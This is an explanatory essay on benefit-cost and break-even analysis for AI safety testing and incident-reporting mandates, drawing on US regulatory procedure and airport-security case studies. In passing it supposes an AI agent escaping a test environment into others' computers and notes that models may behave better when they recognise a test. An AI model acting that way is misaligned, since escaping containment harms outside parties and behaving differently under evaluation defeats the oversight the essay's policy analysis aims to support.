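# Benefit-cost thresholds for mandatory AI safety testing and incident reporting when losses count more than gains

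## What a benefit-cost test asks of a safety rule

Benefit-cost analysis compares a rule's total benefits to society with its total costs, in money where possible. Governments use it to judge rules on air pollution, workplace safety and much else, and they can also use it for rules on companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Lawmakers who worry about dangerous AI models have looked mainly to two mandates, or legal duties, one to test a model before release and the other to report incidents afterward.

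Under a testing mandate, someone must evaluate a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the developer may release it. A law might give outside biologists a month to test whether a new model can offer an untrained person effective help with a pathogen, and forbid release until they report. An incident-reporting mandate applies later and requires the developer to tell an authority about harms, near misses or dangerous behaviour. If one of its AI agents broke out of a test environment and into someone else's computers, the developer might have fifteen days to notify a government office, even if nobody had lost money.

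The bookkeeping for such rules takes some getting used to. When a company decides whether to release a model, the good the model will do is the benefit and the accidents are the cost. In the analysis of a rule, these change places. The harms that the rule prevents are its benefits. Its costs are the evaluators, the staff time and the paperwork, together with forgone benefits, meaning the good an AI model would have done had the rule not delayed, changed or blocked it. Suppose a medical model would save hospitals $2 million a day, and a mandatory test holds it back for thirty days. The rule has then cost $60 million before anyone pays an evaluator. (If the hospitals already have an older model that does three quarters of the same work, the figure is $15 million.)

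### From baseline to net benefit

US analysts first have to explain why a rule is necessary, usually by naming a market failure. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, lists externalities and asymmetric information among the traditional kinds. Both fit AI well enough. An externality is an effect on people outside a transaction, such as the victims of an attack that a criminal planned with a model's help. A developer that pays for only part of that damage has too little reason to prevent it. Information is asymmetric because the developer knows far more about its model than the public does.

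The test then compares the rule with a baseline, the world as it would be without the rule, and counts only the differences. If a developer already spends $8 million testing a model and would have to spend $10 million under a mandate, the mandate costs it $2 million. Likewise, if the company's own tests would have caught a dangerous model anyway, catching it does not count as a benefit of the mandate.

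The analyst also has to compare alternatives. Suppose, using invented figures, that incident reporting alone would cost $20 million a year and bring benefits of $60 million. Adding tests for the few most capable models would raise the cost to $100 million and the benefits to $170 million, and testing every model would raise them to $400 million and $430 million. Subtracting costs from benefits gives net benefits of $40 million, $70 million and $30 million. All three versions are better than no rule, but testing every model is a poor choice because extending the tests beyond the most capable models adds $300 million in costs and only $260 million in benefits.

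For AI safety rules, the benefits are the hard part to estimate because they depend on disasters that may never happen. Analysts calculate an expected value by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster has an expected cost of $50 million a year. A rule that halves the chance has an expected benefit of $25 million a year, although it will have no visible benefit in almost every year.

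A dollar today is worth more than a dollar in thirty years, partly because its owner can invest it, so analysts discount future sums at a yearly rate. A sum X that arrives t years from now has a present value of X / (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate after inflation. The choice of r greatly affects the result. Preventing $1 billion of damage thirty years from now is worth about $552 million today at 2%, $412 million at 3%, and only $131 million at 7%.

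Economists disagree on the discount rate. Some take it from market interest rates, and others derive it from a model of economic growth, the Ramsey approach. Cordes gives the British government's version, which adds 1.5% for impatience to 2% for the growth that will make later generations richer, for a total of 3.5%. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews federal rules, notes in *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* that a rule's benefits never arrive substantially before its costs. A higher rate therefore tends to count against a rule that costs money now to prevent a disaster later.

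An analyst should list even the effects that can't be expressed in money. Cordes suggests asking how large such an effect would have to be to change the decision, which is the idea behind break-even analysis. He also says analysts should at least do a sensitivity analysis, which tests how the result changes with the assumptions.

### The value of a statistical life

Many of the harms that matter most are deaths, so an analyst needs to value them in money to compare them with costs such as evaluators' fees. The usual measure is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, expressed per death avoided. If 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying from some hazard, on average one of them will die. If each would pay $1,000 to remove the risk, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one death, so the VSL is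 $10 million. US agencies use figures of about that size.

The people in the example are making the same kind of trade as someone who pays more for a safer car, not putting a price on a particular person. Multiplied across many deaths, though, the number dominates any analysis of a serious disaster. At $10 million each, 10,000 deaths add $100 billion to the calculation, before counting property damage.

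Regulators have been criticized both for putting a money value on lives and for declining to. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) describes a hostile 1985 headline about the Reagan administration's price for a life, and the outrage in early 2026 when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health gains from cleaner air. Critics accused the agency of valuing life at zero.

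### Who has to run the test

In the United States, the general duty to weigh a rule's benefits against its costs comes mainly from presidents. Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981 told agencies to regulate only if the benefits outweighed the costs. Bill Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which requires that the benefits "justify" the costs, a looser standard that leaves room for effects without a price. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi note in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (2026) that Clinton's order has survived every administration since, including the present one.

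The full analysis is compulsory only for large rules, and the agency sends it to OIRA with the draft rule. According to an FAQ from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office that includes OIRA, a rule qualifies if it will probably have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. It also qualifies if it would materially harm a sector of the economy, jobs, public health or several other listed interests. Joe Biden raised the dollar threshold to $200 million in 2023, but Donald Trump revoked that order in 2025, restoring the $100 million figure. In September 2026, OIRA cleared proposed bank guidance as falling below that threshold, The Paypers reported in *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026).

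Trump also extended this review to regulators that had historically operated independently of the White House. They must now submit their drafts under OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025). An AI testing rule from the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and competition regulator, would therefore face the same review as one from a cabinet department.

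A rule can survive a negative cost-benefit assessment. Under new Department of Transportation procedures that took effect in May 2026, staff must either produce a cost-benefit analysis or explain why none is warranted. According to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026), they may also defend a rule whose assessment was negative. But politics matters more than procedure. Stuart Shapiro, an OIRA analyst from 1998 to 2003, writes in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) that when the analysis went against a president's preferences, the preferences almost always prevailed.

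Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, excerpted by Speck (2026) in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, object that a benefit-cost test ignores the distributional and fiscal goals of tax and benefit programmes. This objection is weaker for safety rules, because their main purpose is to prevent harm, and the test is meant to count the harm prevented.

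Congress and state legislatures can impose duties on AI developers without running a benefit-cost test, and much of the current activity on AI takes the form of bills. Congress can also bar an agency from basing its decisions on that test. Mondaq cites the Clean Air Act as the standing example, because Congress told the EPA to set air standards without weighing industry's costs against the monetary value of health benefits. In the European Union, the Commission drafts laws and writes impact assessments for proposals with significant expected effects. It published one with its draft AI Act in 2021, but the duties on general-purpose models were added later, during negotiations.

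### Circular A-4, rewritten and restored

OMB first issued Circular A-4, its instructions to agencies on how to do the analysis, on 17 September 2003. OMB proposed no changes until the draft of April 2023, as Febrizio, Hay and Xie note in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, and finished the new version that November.

Three of the changes would matter for AI. Under the 2003 text, agencies calculate with two discount rates, 3% and 7%. The 2023 version had a single default of 2%, which gives distant disasters far more weight. The 2003 text also focuses on effects on US citizens and residents and reports foreign effects separately, while the 2023 version gave agencies more room to count global effects. If a pandemic struck every country equally, about one in 25 deaths would be in the United States, so counting global deaths could raise the headline damage by a factor of about 25. The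 2023 version also invited agencies to give extra weight to gains and losses that fall on poorer people.

Cordes, one of OMB's eight peer reviewers, praised the draft's coverage of the research but disagreed with several of its conclusions. He thought its 1.7% discount rate was falsely precise, and probably too low because central banks had held interest rates down during the years used to estimate it. He would have preferred 3%, with lower and higher rates alongside. (OMB rounded up to 2%.) He also warned that income weights would combine efficiency and fairness in a single number, and thought officials should see the two separately. *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, from EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data, describes wide expert support for the 2% rate. The disagreement concerns values as well as evidence.

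The revised circular applied only briefly. Agencies had to follow it for proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and for most final rules only from 1 January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). On 31 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), which ordered OMB to revoke the new circular and reinstate the old one. EDGI reports that experts doubt whether this was consistent with the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, one of the statutes behind the circular.

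The 2003 text was still the working guidance in February 2026, according to Cordes, and no successor appears to have followed by early December. OMB's one related notice of the year, *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026), updates Circular A-94 with rates that do not apply to regulation. A-94 covers the government's own spending, and OMB rewrote it in 2023 along similar lines. Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, found it curious that nobody had rescinded that version. If it still stands, a government laboratory that tests AI models comes under guidance from 2023, while a rule that makes companies pay for the same tests comes under guidance from 2003. Graham and Noe (2026), who served at OIRA under George W. Bush and warn readers of their possible bias, expect some of the Biden-era changes to reappear in modified form.

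Agencies now face a second test as well. Under the January 2025 order, an agency that issues a new rule must identify at least ten existing ones for repeal and offset the new rule's costs with the savings. Benefits don't count toward the offset. Fraas and his co-authors think this effectively replaces the benefit-cost test with a comparison of costs and cost savings, which is especially ill-suited to a rule whose whole value lies in preventing disasters. However, the order exempts rules that concern a national security function, and an AI testing rule could plausibly qualify.

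The EPA's decision on health benefits may be the more worrying precedent. In its January 2026 rule on gas turbines, the agency put a dollar value on industry's costs and savings but not on health benefits, because it considered the health estimates too uncertain. Fraas and colleagues point out that the agency's science advisers had supported the earlier methods. Estimates of AI disasters are much less certain than estimates of deaths from air pollution, so an agency that followed the same reasoning would put a dollar value on the cost of testing but not on its benefits.

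### The inequality

For an AI safety rule, most of the steps above reduce to one condition. The rule passes if

λ × e × p × D ≥ C

- C is the rule's yearly cost, forgone benefits included.
- D is the damage that one disaster would do, in money, with deaths converted at the VSL.
- p is the probability that the disaster happens in a given year without the rule.
- e is the share of that probability that the rule removes.
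- λ (lambda), the loss weight, is how many times more a dollar of loss counts than a dollar of gain, so that 1 means no difference.

A safety rule's expected benefit is the expected damage it prevents. Without the rule, expected damage is p × D a year, where p is the yearly probability of a disaster and D is the damage it would do. If the rule removes a fraction e of that probability, expected damage falls to (1 − e) × p × D, so the benefit is e × p × D. Suppose a disaster would do $200 billion of damage, its yearly probability is 1 in 500, and a testing mandate would remove a quarter of that probability. The expected benefit is $100 million a year. If the mandate costs $150 million a year, it fails the test when λ, the weight on avoided damage, is 1. It passes when λ is 2, because the weighted benefit is then $200 million.

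Ordinary practice in effect sets λ at 1. The case for a higher value starts from the observation that people usually demand more money to accept a loss than they would pay for an equal gain, and that many will pay extra to avoid a large risk. Nobody has a reliable number for p, so analysts often use the inequality to work out how high p would have to be for the rule to pass.

Discounting drops out because C and p stay constant from year to year, so it shrinks both sides by the same factor. It matters again if the costs start now but the danger arrives only in a decade. The inequality also leaves out everyday harms that a rule might reduce, and an analyst who can estimate those reductions should add them to the left side.

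The term e contains the most hidden assumptions. Testing a model makes it safer only if somebody withholds or fixes it when the result is bad. If nobody acts on the results of mandated tests, e is zero and the mandate fails the benefit-cost test however large D is.

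## Break-even analysis: how likely a disaster must be for a rule to pay

Break-even analysis, which OMB also calls threshold analysis, means solving the inequality for p, the probability of disaster. Officials then have to judge only whether the real probability is above or below that value.

In the 2003 version of Circular A-4, OMB tells agencies to do a break-even analysis when the effects they can't quantify are likely to be important. Agencies have to ask "How small could the value of the non-quantified benefits be" before the rule's net benefits fall to zero. They should also explain which unquantified effects matter most. The instruction isn't limited to disasters, so an agency could also ask how highly people would have to value their privacy for a privacy rule to justify its cost. For disasters, agencies can usually put at least a rough dollar value on the damage, and the missing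 number is the probability.

### The formula and an example

A rule passes the benefit-cost test if λ × e × p × D ≥ C. As long as λ, e and D are all above zero, dividing both sides by them gives

p ≥ C / (λ × e × D)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, p*:

p* = C / (λ × e × D)

If the real yearly probability is above p*, the rule is worth more than it costs.

Suppose a testing mandate costs $500 million a year, forgone benefits included, and removes 20% of the probability of a disaster that would kill 10,000 people. At $10 million per death, the disaster would do $100 billion in damage. If it were certain to happen this year, the mandate would be worth $20 billion. With λ at 1, the break-even probability p* is $500 million / $20 billion, or 2.5% a year, which is once in 40 years on average. With λ at 2, p* falls to 1.25%.

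Without the mandate, the disaster would happen once in 40 years. The mandate stops one disaster in five, so it would avert one every 200 years. An agency that reports one of these figures as the other makes its rule look five times better or worse than it is.

"Once in 40 years" is also an average, so a period without a disaster is weak evidence that the risk is lower. If the true annual probability is 2.5%, there is a 78% chance that ten years pass without a disaster.

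Changing one input at a time by a factor of ten gives the following results.

| Change to the example | C | e | D | p* per year | Once in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | 20% | $100 billion | 2.5% | 40 years |
| Cost ten times higher | $5 billion | 20% | $100 billion | 25% | 4 years |
| Cost ten times lower | $50 million | 20% | $100 billion | 0.25% | 400 years |
| Damage ten times higher | $500 million | 20% | $1 trillion | 0.25% | 400 years |
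| Damage ten times lower | $500 million | 20% | $10 billion | 25% | 4 years |
| Mandate ten times less effective | $500 million | 2% | $100 billion | 25% | 4 years |
| Mandate perfectly effective | $500 million | 100% | $100 billion | 0.5% | 200 years |

Raising the mandate's effectiveness, e, can lower the break-even probability, p*, at most fivefold, because e can't exceed 100%. But lowering e can raise p* without limit, because e can be arbitrarily close to zero. Errors in the inputs also multiply. If the cost is twice its estimate, and the effectiveness and damage are each half of theirs, p* is eight times higher, at 20%.

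### Airport body scanners

Most of the well-documented uses of this method come from the US Department of Homeland Security. *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* (Farrow and Shapiro, 2009) describes how security rules had largely not undergone the benefit-cost analysis applied to other major rules, partly because nobody understood the probabilities well. The department turned to break-even analysis instead.

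Its clearest example is the body scanner, which can find non-metallic explosives that a metal detector misses. The department's Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, began installing scanners in 2008. A federal appeals court later ordered TSA to take public comments on them, and in 2013 TSA published a proposed rule without a break-even figure. Researchers at George Mason University's Mercatus Center objected that TSA had classified the details of its risk analysis. They asked for an estimate of how much the chance of a successful attack had fallen or, failing that, a break-even analysis.

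TSA added a break-even analysis to its 2016 final rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*. It estimated the loss if a bomber destroyed each of five types of aircraft and killed everyone on board, valuing each death at $9.1 million and adding the price of the plane and the emergency response. The loss was about $1.1 billion for a fairly full Boeing 737-700 and $4.8 billion for an Airbus A380. The scanners cost $204.57 million a year, so they would break even by averting one attack on a 737-700 every 5.25 years or one on an A380 every 23.5 years. TSA left out the wider damage from an attack, such as fear of flying, so the real break-even frequency should be lower.

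Even the cost, C, which regulators usually treat as easy to estimate, was uncertain. TSA first put it at $295.56 million a year in the proposed rule, then cut the figure by almost a third after recalculating the staff time.

In the published rule, TSA did not estimate how often attacks would happen (p) or what share of them scanners would stop (e). It counted only attacks averted, which combined p and e into a single number and left readers to judge both at once. That was enough for the legal process, since GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Department of Homeland Security, Transportation Security Administration* (2016) that TSA had complied with the applicable requirements.

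Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist, had already published a more explicit calculation in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners* (2011). They estimated that TSA's plan for 1,800 scanners would cost $1.2 billion a year. They put the damage from an attack between $2 billion, for a plane and its passengers, and $50 billion, for an attack that also hurt the wider economy, with an average of $26 billion. They estimated that scanners would reduce the risk by 7.5%. Dividing $1.2 billion by 7.5% of $26 billion gives a break-even attack probability of 61.5% a year, or more than one attack every two years.

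That sounds far worse for the scanners than TSA's figures, mostly because the two sides counted different things, as Stewart and Mueller's calculation of the 7.5% shows.

Stewart and Mueller modelled a bomb plot as a series of obstacles and assumed a probability for each. Ten existing layers of security, such as intelligence work and document checks, each had a 10% chance of catching the plotter. Passengers and crew had a 50% chance of stopping the bomber on board, the bomb had a 75% chance of going off, and the plane had a 75% chance of crashing if it did. Under these assumptions, 9.8% of plots would succeed without scanners. They then assumed that scanners had a 50% chance of defeating the plot at each of three stages, which cut the success rate to 1.2%. That is a reduction of 8.6 percentage points, and they used a range from 5 to 10.

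The 7.5% is therefore a share of all plots, including the nine in ten that would have failed anyway. Stewart and Mueller describe the 61.5% as the chance of an attack that would otherwise succeed, but in their model it makes more sense as the chance of a plot. Over a century at break-even, there would be about 61 plots. Without scanners, about six would bring down a plane, and scanners would prevent between four and five of those. That is one averted attack every 22 years, within TSA's range.

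An analysis of AI rules could easily confuse the share of all attempted attacks that a rule stops with the share of otherwise successful attacks that it stops. Suppose existing safeguards stop 90% of attempts to use a model for a biological attack, and a mandated test would stop another 5% of all attempts. The test would then halve the remaining danger. An analyst who multiplies the 5% by the probability of a successful attack, instead of the probability of an attempt, will understate the test's benefit by a factor of ten.

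The model has other weaknesses, which Stewart and Mueller mostly acknowledge. It treats the layers of security as independent, although a plotter who can evade an intelligence agency is probably better than most at getting through a checkpoint. If so, the model underestimates how many plots would succeed without scanners, and therefore how much the scanners are worth. When Stewart and Mueller allowed for a risk reduction of up to 20%, the break-even probability fell to between 39% and 53%.

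They also tested how certain the result was by repeatedly drawing the damage and the risk reduction at random from the ranges they thought plausible. At the break-even probability, the scanners paid for themselves in only about half of the draws. For a 90% chance of a net benefit, there would have to be between 1.6 and 3.3 attacks a year. If the other inputs are as uncertain as they were here, an official who approves a rule because the probability is just above p* is accepting close to even odds that its costs will exceed its benefits.

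TSA's own *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) for the Procurement of Advanced Imaging Technology (AIT)* (June 2011), which stayed classified until April 2024, assumes that a body-bomb attack takes place. It calculates the benefit of scanners as the damage they would prevent minus the lifetime cost of the machines. Very expensive precautions can pass a test that treats the attack as certain. Comparing the harm a dangerous AI model could do with the price of testing it has the same flaw, because it leaves out how likely that harm is.

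### Solving for effectiveness instead

If we assume a value for the probability, the same equation gives the break-even value of e. Tom LaTourrette and Henry Willis of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, did this for a rule that would require US citizens to show a passport or similar document when returning home by land. The proposed versions would cost between $260 million and $520 million a year.

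To estimate the risk of terrorism, LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, used a model that insurers use. It covers dozens of kinds of attack on several thousand targets, with probabilities that come from panels of experts who meet twice a year. The expected loss was between $2.7 billion and $5.2 billion a year. Dividing the rule's cost by this loss gives the share of the loss that the rule must prevent to break even, which was between 7% and 13% for the version that the border agency preferred.

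That is a lot to expect from a document check, since the rule would have to prevent 7% to 13% of all terrorism losses in the model, including those from attacks by people who never cross a land border. But if the true risk were twice as high, the rule would need to remove only half that share. The model also leaves out indirect economic losses, government property and casualties who were not employees, so the real threshold is lower, by an unknown amount. LaTourrette and Willis concluded that a break-even analysis shows only "what a regulation needs to achieve, not what it actually will achieve."

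They preferred this approach to counting averted attacks because terrorists adapt. If airports become harder to attack, some plotters will choose trains, and an analysis of airports alone would count those attacks as prevented. Similarly, a criminal who can't get help from a tested AI model may turn to one that nobody had to test, perhaps from another country, so e has to measure the fall in the total probability of disaster.

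### Which numbers are plausible?

Once analysts have p*, they must judge whether the real probability is above it. This is sometimes easy. A mandate is difficult to defend if it breaks even only when a $100 billion disaster happens every four years. A p* of 2.5% is much harder to judge, because reasonable people could put the risk of an AI disaster on either side of it.

In the scanner debate, critics told TSA that there had been no successful attacks from US airports since September 2001, including before it installed any scanners, so the scanners could not have made the difference. TSA replied that the lack of successful attacks "actually lends support to the opposite conclusion," because security measures may have deterred attackers. It is reasonable to count deterrence, but if a decade without attacks supports the rule and an attack would support it too, no record could count against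 the rule. The people who run a mandate should say in advance what record would lead them to lower their estimate of p or e.

Recorded AI incidents are mostly near misses and smaller harms, and officials will have to decide how much to infer from these about large disasters.

### Comparing several rules

A break-even probability doesn't show which of several rules is best. A lighter mandate that costs $100 million a year and cuts the probability of the same disaster by a tenth breaks even at 1%, while the $500 million mandate breaks even at 2.5%. If the real probability is 3%, the lighter mandate has the larger net benefit, $200 million a year against $100 million. At 5%, the heavier mandate has the larger net benefit, $500 million against $400 million.

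To choose between the two mandates, an analyst needs the break-even probability for the extra spending. The heavier mandate costs $400 million more and removes another 10% of the probability of a disaster, so the extra money pays off only if that probability is above 4% a year. Someone who thinks it is 3% should support the lighter mandate and oppose the heavier one.

TSA did not do this for its published rule. It described in words the advantages and disadvantages of four alternatives to scanning as the main method, including pat-downs of randomly chosen passengers and swab tests for explosives, but gave a break-even figure only for the scanners. The classified analysis did put numbers on pat-downs, but only for the case in which an attack takes place. Researchers outside TSA had already studied alternatives for another threat, a repeat of the September 2001 attacks. In *Terrorism Risks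 and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller examined a package that would cut the air marshal budget by 75%, to $300 million a year, double the budget for armed pilots to $44 million, and spend $13.5 million on extra cockpit barriers.

When several rules address the same disaster, break-even analysis can also count the same benefit more than once. At the time of Stewart and Mueller's paper, TSA described its system as 21 layers of security. If each layer only has to avert one attack every 20 years or so to be justified, the same attack can be used to justify all 21. Stewart and Mueller's accounting prevents this because the shares of risk removed by all the layers can't add up to more than 100%.

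Suppose governments adopt five AI mandates, each costing $500 million a year and each able to remove 20% of the probability of the same $100 billion disaster. Analysed alone, each breaks even if the annual probability of the disaster is 2.5%. If each mandate removes 20% of whatever probability the others have left, the five together remove about 67%, not 100%. The package costs $2.5 billion a year, so it breaks even at an annual probability of 3.7%.

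The first four mandates cut the probability of disaster to 41% of its original level, so the fifth removes only about 8% of the original probability and breaks even at 6.1%. Someone who believes the real probability is 4% should prefer the whole package to no rules, but still oppose the fifth mandate. Real mandates could overlap more than this calculation assumes if they all catch the same models, or less if a reporting rule reveals dangers that testers then learn to look for.

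The remedy is to include existing rules in the baseline and test each new rule against the risk that remains. This is hard when the rules come from different governments. If Congress, a state and the European Union all require tests of the same model, each can honestly report that its own law breaks even, but nobody is responsible for checking whether the laws break even together.

### The case for doing it anyway

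Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran OIRA in Barack Obama's first term, is the most prominent defender of break-even analysis. In *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), he argues that agencies often have to decide on rules whose costs or benefits they can't quantify. He thinks numbers help protect regulatory decisions from anecdotes, dogma and interest groups. Break-even analysis keeps some of that protection when part of the calculation is missing, because officials at least have to state what they would need to believe to justify the rule.

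Sunstein (2013), in *Nonquantifiable*, argues that break-even analysis is most useful when an agency can put a lower or upper bound on the benefits. Suppose officials are confident that the yearly probability of a particular AI disaster is between 0.1% and 1%. The $500 million mandate has a p* of 2.5%, so its costs would exceed its benefits across the whole range. A $10 million reporting rule that removed the same 20% of the risk would have a p* of 0.05%, so its benefits would exceed its costs even at the low end. If the rule cost $100 million, p* would be 0.5%, which is inside the range, and officials would have to decide some other way.

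In *Breaking Bad*, the law professor Daniel Farber (2014) doubts that agencies can set such bounds. Agencies turn to break-even analysis when they know too little for an ordinary estimate, so it may be optimistic to trust their high and low figures. He lists disasters that officials failed to anticipate, including the use of airliners as weapons and the tsunami that led to nuclear meltdowns in Japan. Groups tend to suppress dissent, and officials who have approved many similar projects without an accident come to see the risk as negligible. A break-even number could then make them overconfident.

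Farber also warns that officials may ignore a small chance of much greater damage. This is a serious error, but the formula doesn't require it. Suppose the disaster in the first example has a 90% chance of doing $10 billion of damage and a 10% chance of doing $1 trillion. An analyst who uses the most likely figure gets a p* of 25%. Using the average damage, $109 billion, gives 2.3%. D should always be the average, even when it doesn't resemble the damage any particular disaster would do.

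In Farber's reading, OMB recommends break-even figures as one aid to a decision, while Sunstein would let them decide nearly every case in which an agency can't fully quantify costs and benefits. OMB's more cautious position seems safer for AI, because nearly all the inputs are open to dispute. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, who proposed adding catastrophic risks such as AI to Circular A-4, reached a similar view in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (2022). He wanted agencies to provide numbers with a full written justification, and warned against demanding "implausibly definite justifications" for rules that address such uncertain dangers. He wrote that no public regulatory assessment had yet tried to put a value on regulating hostile or misaligned AI.

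In *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits* (2014), the legal scholar Richard Revesz welcomed the push for break-even analysis, provided it did not draw attention and money away from measuring the benefits themselves. For AI mandates, the most promising place to start measuring is probably e. Evaluators can't rerun history to count disasters, but they can build models with known dangerous abilities, mix them with safe ones, and see how many of the dangerous ones the mandated tests catch.

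## What mandatory testing costs

The yearly cost of a testing mandate, C, has four parts: running the tests, the time developers' staff spend preparing documents and answering the regulator's questions, the delay before users get a model, and the loss to users of models that developers withdraw or never build. Nearly all the published estimates cover the tests and the paperwork, which are probably the smaller part of the total.

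### Running the tests

Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, put the price of a high-quality set of pre-deployment evaluations at about $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated $191 million Google spent training its Gemini model. Wilson worked for the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and gave no breakdown of the $235,000. She called the comparison "back-of-the-napkin math" and argued that testing would still be cheap even if her estimate was off by a large factor.

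Both numbers have grown since. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that training a leading model in 2024 would cost about $1 billion, and the next generation about $10 billion. Even past training costs are uncertain. Wilson used $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, while the 2025 paper uses $41 million.

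Evaluations cost more now because newer ones give the model tools and a long task. Older benchmarks were lists of questions, and researchers found that they could often drop 99% of the questions and still rank the models correctly. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), nobody has cut the cost of the newer kind by more than a factor of about 3.5 without spoiling the rankings. One run of a single benchmark can cost $2,829, and a benchmark in which models try to replicate research papers costs about $9,500.

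The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks. Repeating every test eight times would cost about $320,000, the article's most striking total, but that is about $36,000 per model, still far below Wilson's figure. These benchmarks measure general ability, not danger, but repetition matters even more in safety tests because one success may be enough to do harm. If a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten, a single run will miss this 90% of the time, and eight runs will miss it 43% of the time.

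Models may behave better when they recognise a test, so researchers try to make tests resemble ordinary use, which adds to the cost. The experiments in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cost about $204,000 in access to commercial models, plus another $32,000 for discarded early versions. Checking whether the tests looked realistic cost about as much as the tests themselves. A routine release test should cost less than this research did, but this one study of one problem cost as much as Wilson's total allowance.

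Comparing models with human experts is also expensive. Testers often need this comparison to know whether a model's performance is alarming, and METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, notes that most benchmarks of AI research ability have no human comparison or only a short one. Experts made 71 attempts at METR's own earlier benchmark, with a limit of eight hours each. If every attempt had lasted eight hours, the total would be about $85,000 at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed in a later study described by The Decoder. Running a model through the same benchmark once costs less than $1,000 in computing.

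Evaluators rarely publish their budgets. The closest available figure comes from a talk for the research group FAR.AI, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, in which the speaker remarked that thorough and timely evaluation might cost "on the order of millions of dollars per year." The speaker says this is because a given ability gets cheaper to run soon after it appears, but evaluators have to test the newest abilities while they are still expensive.

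A cautious analyst might therefore multiply Wilson's figure by ten, to $2.35 million per model. That is about 0.2% of a $1 billion training run, but the benefit-cost test compares the mandate's cost with the harm it prevents, not with the training budget. Ten such evaluations a year would cost $23.5 million. If testing had no other costs, a mandate that removes 20% of the probability of a $100 billion disaster would break even when that probability is about 0.12% a year, or once in 850 years.

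### When is an expensive test justified?

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. EU law also requires regulators' demands to be proportionate. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain what proportionality could mean for a particular test. Several of them work at the European AI Office, which oversees these duties, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

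Under one account, an evaluation is proportionate if it is suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if it gives enough information about the risk, which depends on how realistic, sensitive, specific and rigorous the evaluation is. It is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. The burden includes money, computing and staff time, and intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of the model or interruptions to its use.

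Suppose two tests detect equally well whether a model can break into computers, and one costs $50,000 while the other costs $500,000. A regulator can't require the expensive one. But if the expensive test detects more, both can count as necessary, and the regulator has to decide whether the extra information is worth $450,000.

The necessity condition, which rules out a test if a cheaper one can provide the same thing, will often leave several tests to choose from. Mougan and colleagues, for example, compare three ways of testing whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is the cheapest and points the model to the relevant code. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most. The condition eliminates none of them because each can provide something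 that the others can't provide more cheaply.

One suggestion is to start with the cheap test and move to the next only if the result is worrying or unclear. If a $20,000 test cleared seven of ten models and the other three needed a $2 million evaluation, the total would be $6.2 million instead of $20 million. The saving is real only if the seven models lack the ability being tested, because a model can also fail when testers prompt it badly.

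The balance condition is looser than a benefit-cost test, because a safety test whose costs slightly exceed its benefits could still pass. Mougan and colleagues put no money value on information or intrusiveness, and say that weighing the two remains an open problem. Their framework is most useful for getting the same information at a lower cost.

### Staff and paperwork

The most detailed official estimates of compliance costs cover rules that only partly resemble a testing mandate. California's privacy regulator wanted businesses to assess the risks of certain uses of personal information, and to give people notice and choices when software makes important decisions about them. In a report for the regulator, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost to businesses by multiplying hours by wages by the number of businesses.

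Industry sources suggested that risk assessments would take 120 hours per business. The economists used an hourly wage of $56.40, the simple average for clerical staff, compliance officers and lawyers, which gave $6,768 per business. They didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law would have to comply, so they tried 25%, 50% and 100%. The three results averaged $207 million for the first year, with later years at 15% to 30% of that. They assumed the requirements for automated decisions would take 240 to 360 hours of a software developer's time, or $21,874 to $32,810 per business and $835 million in all.

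The 120 hours cover only the work the new rule would add. A complete assessment usually takes months, but the economists assumed that existing law already required most of it. The draft rule would also have prohibited uses of data whose risks outweighed their benefits, but the economists counted no lost revenue from this because such uses were probably illegal already.

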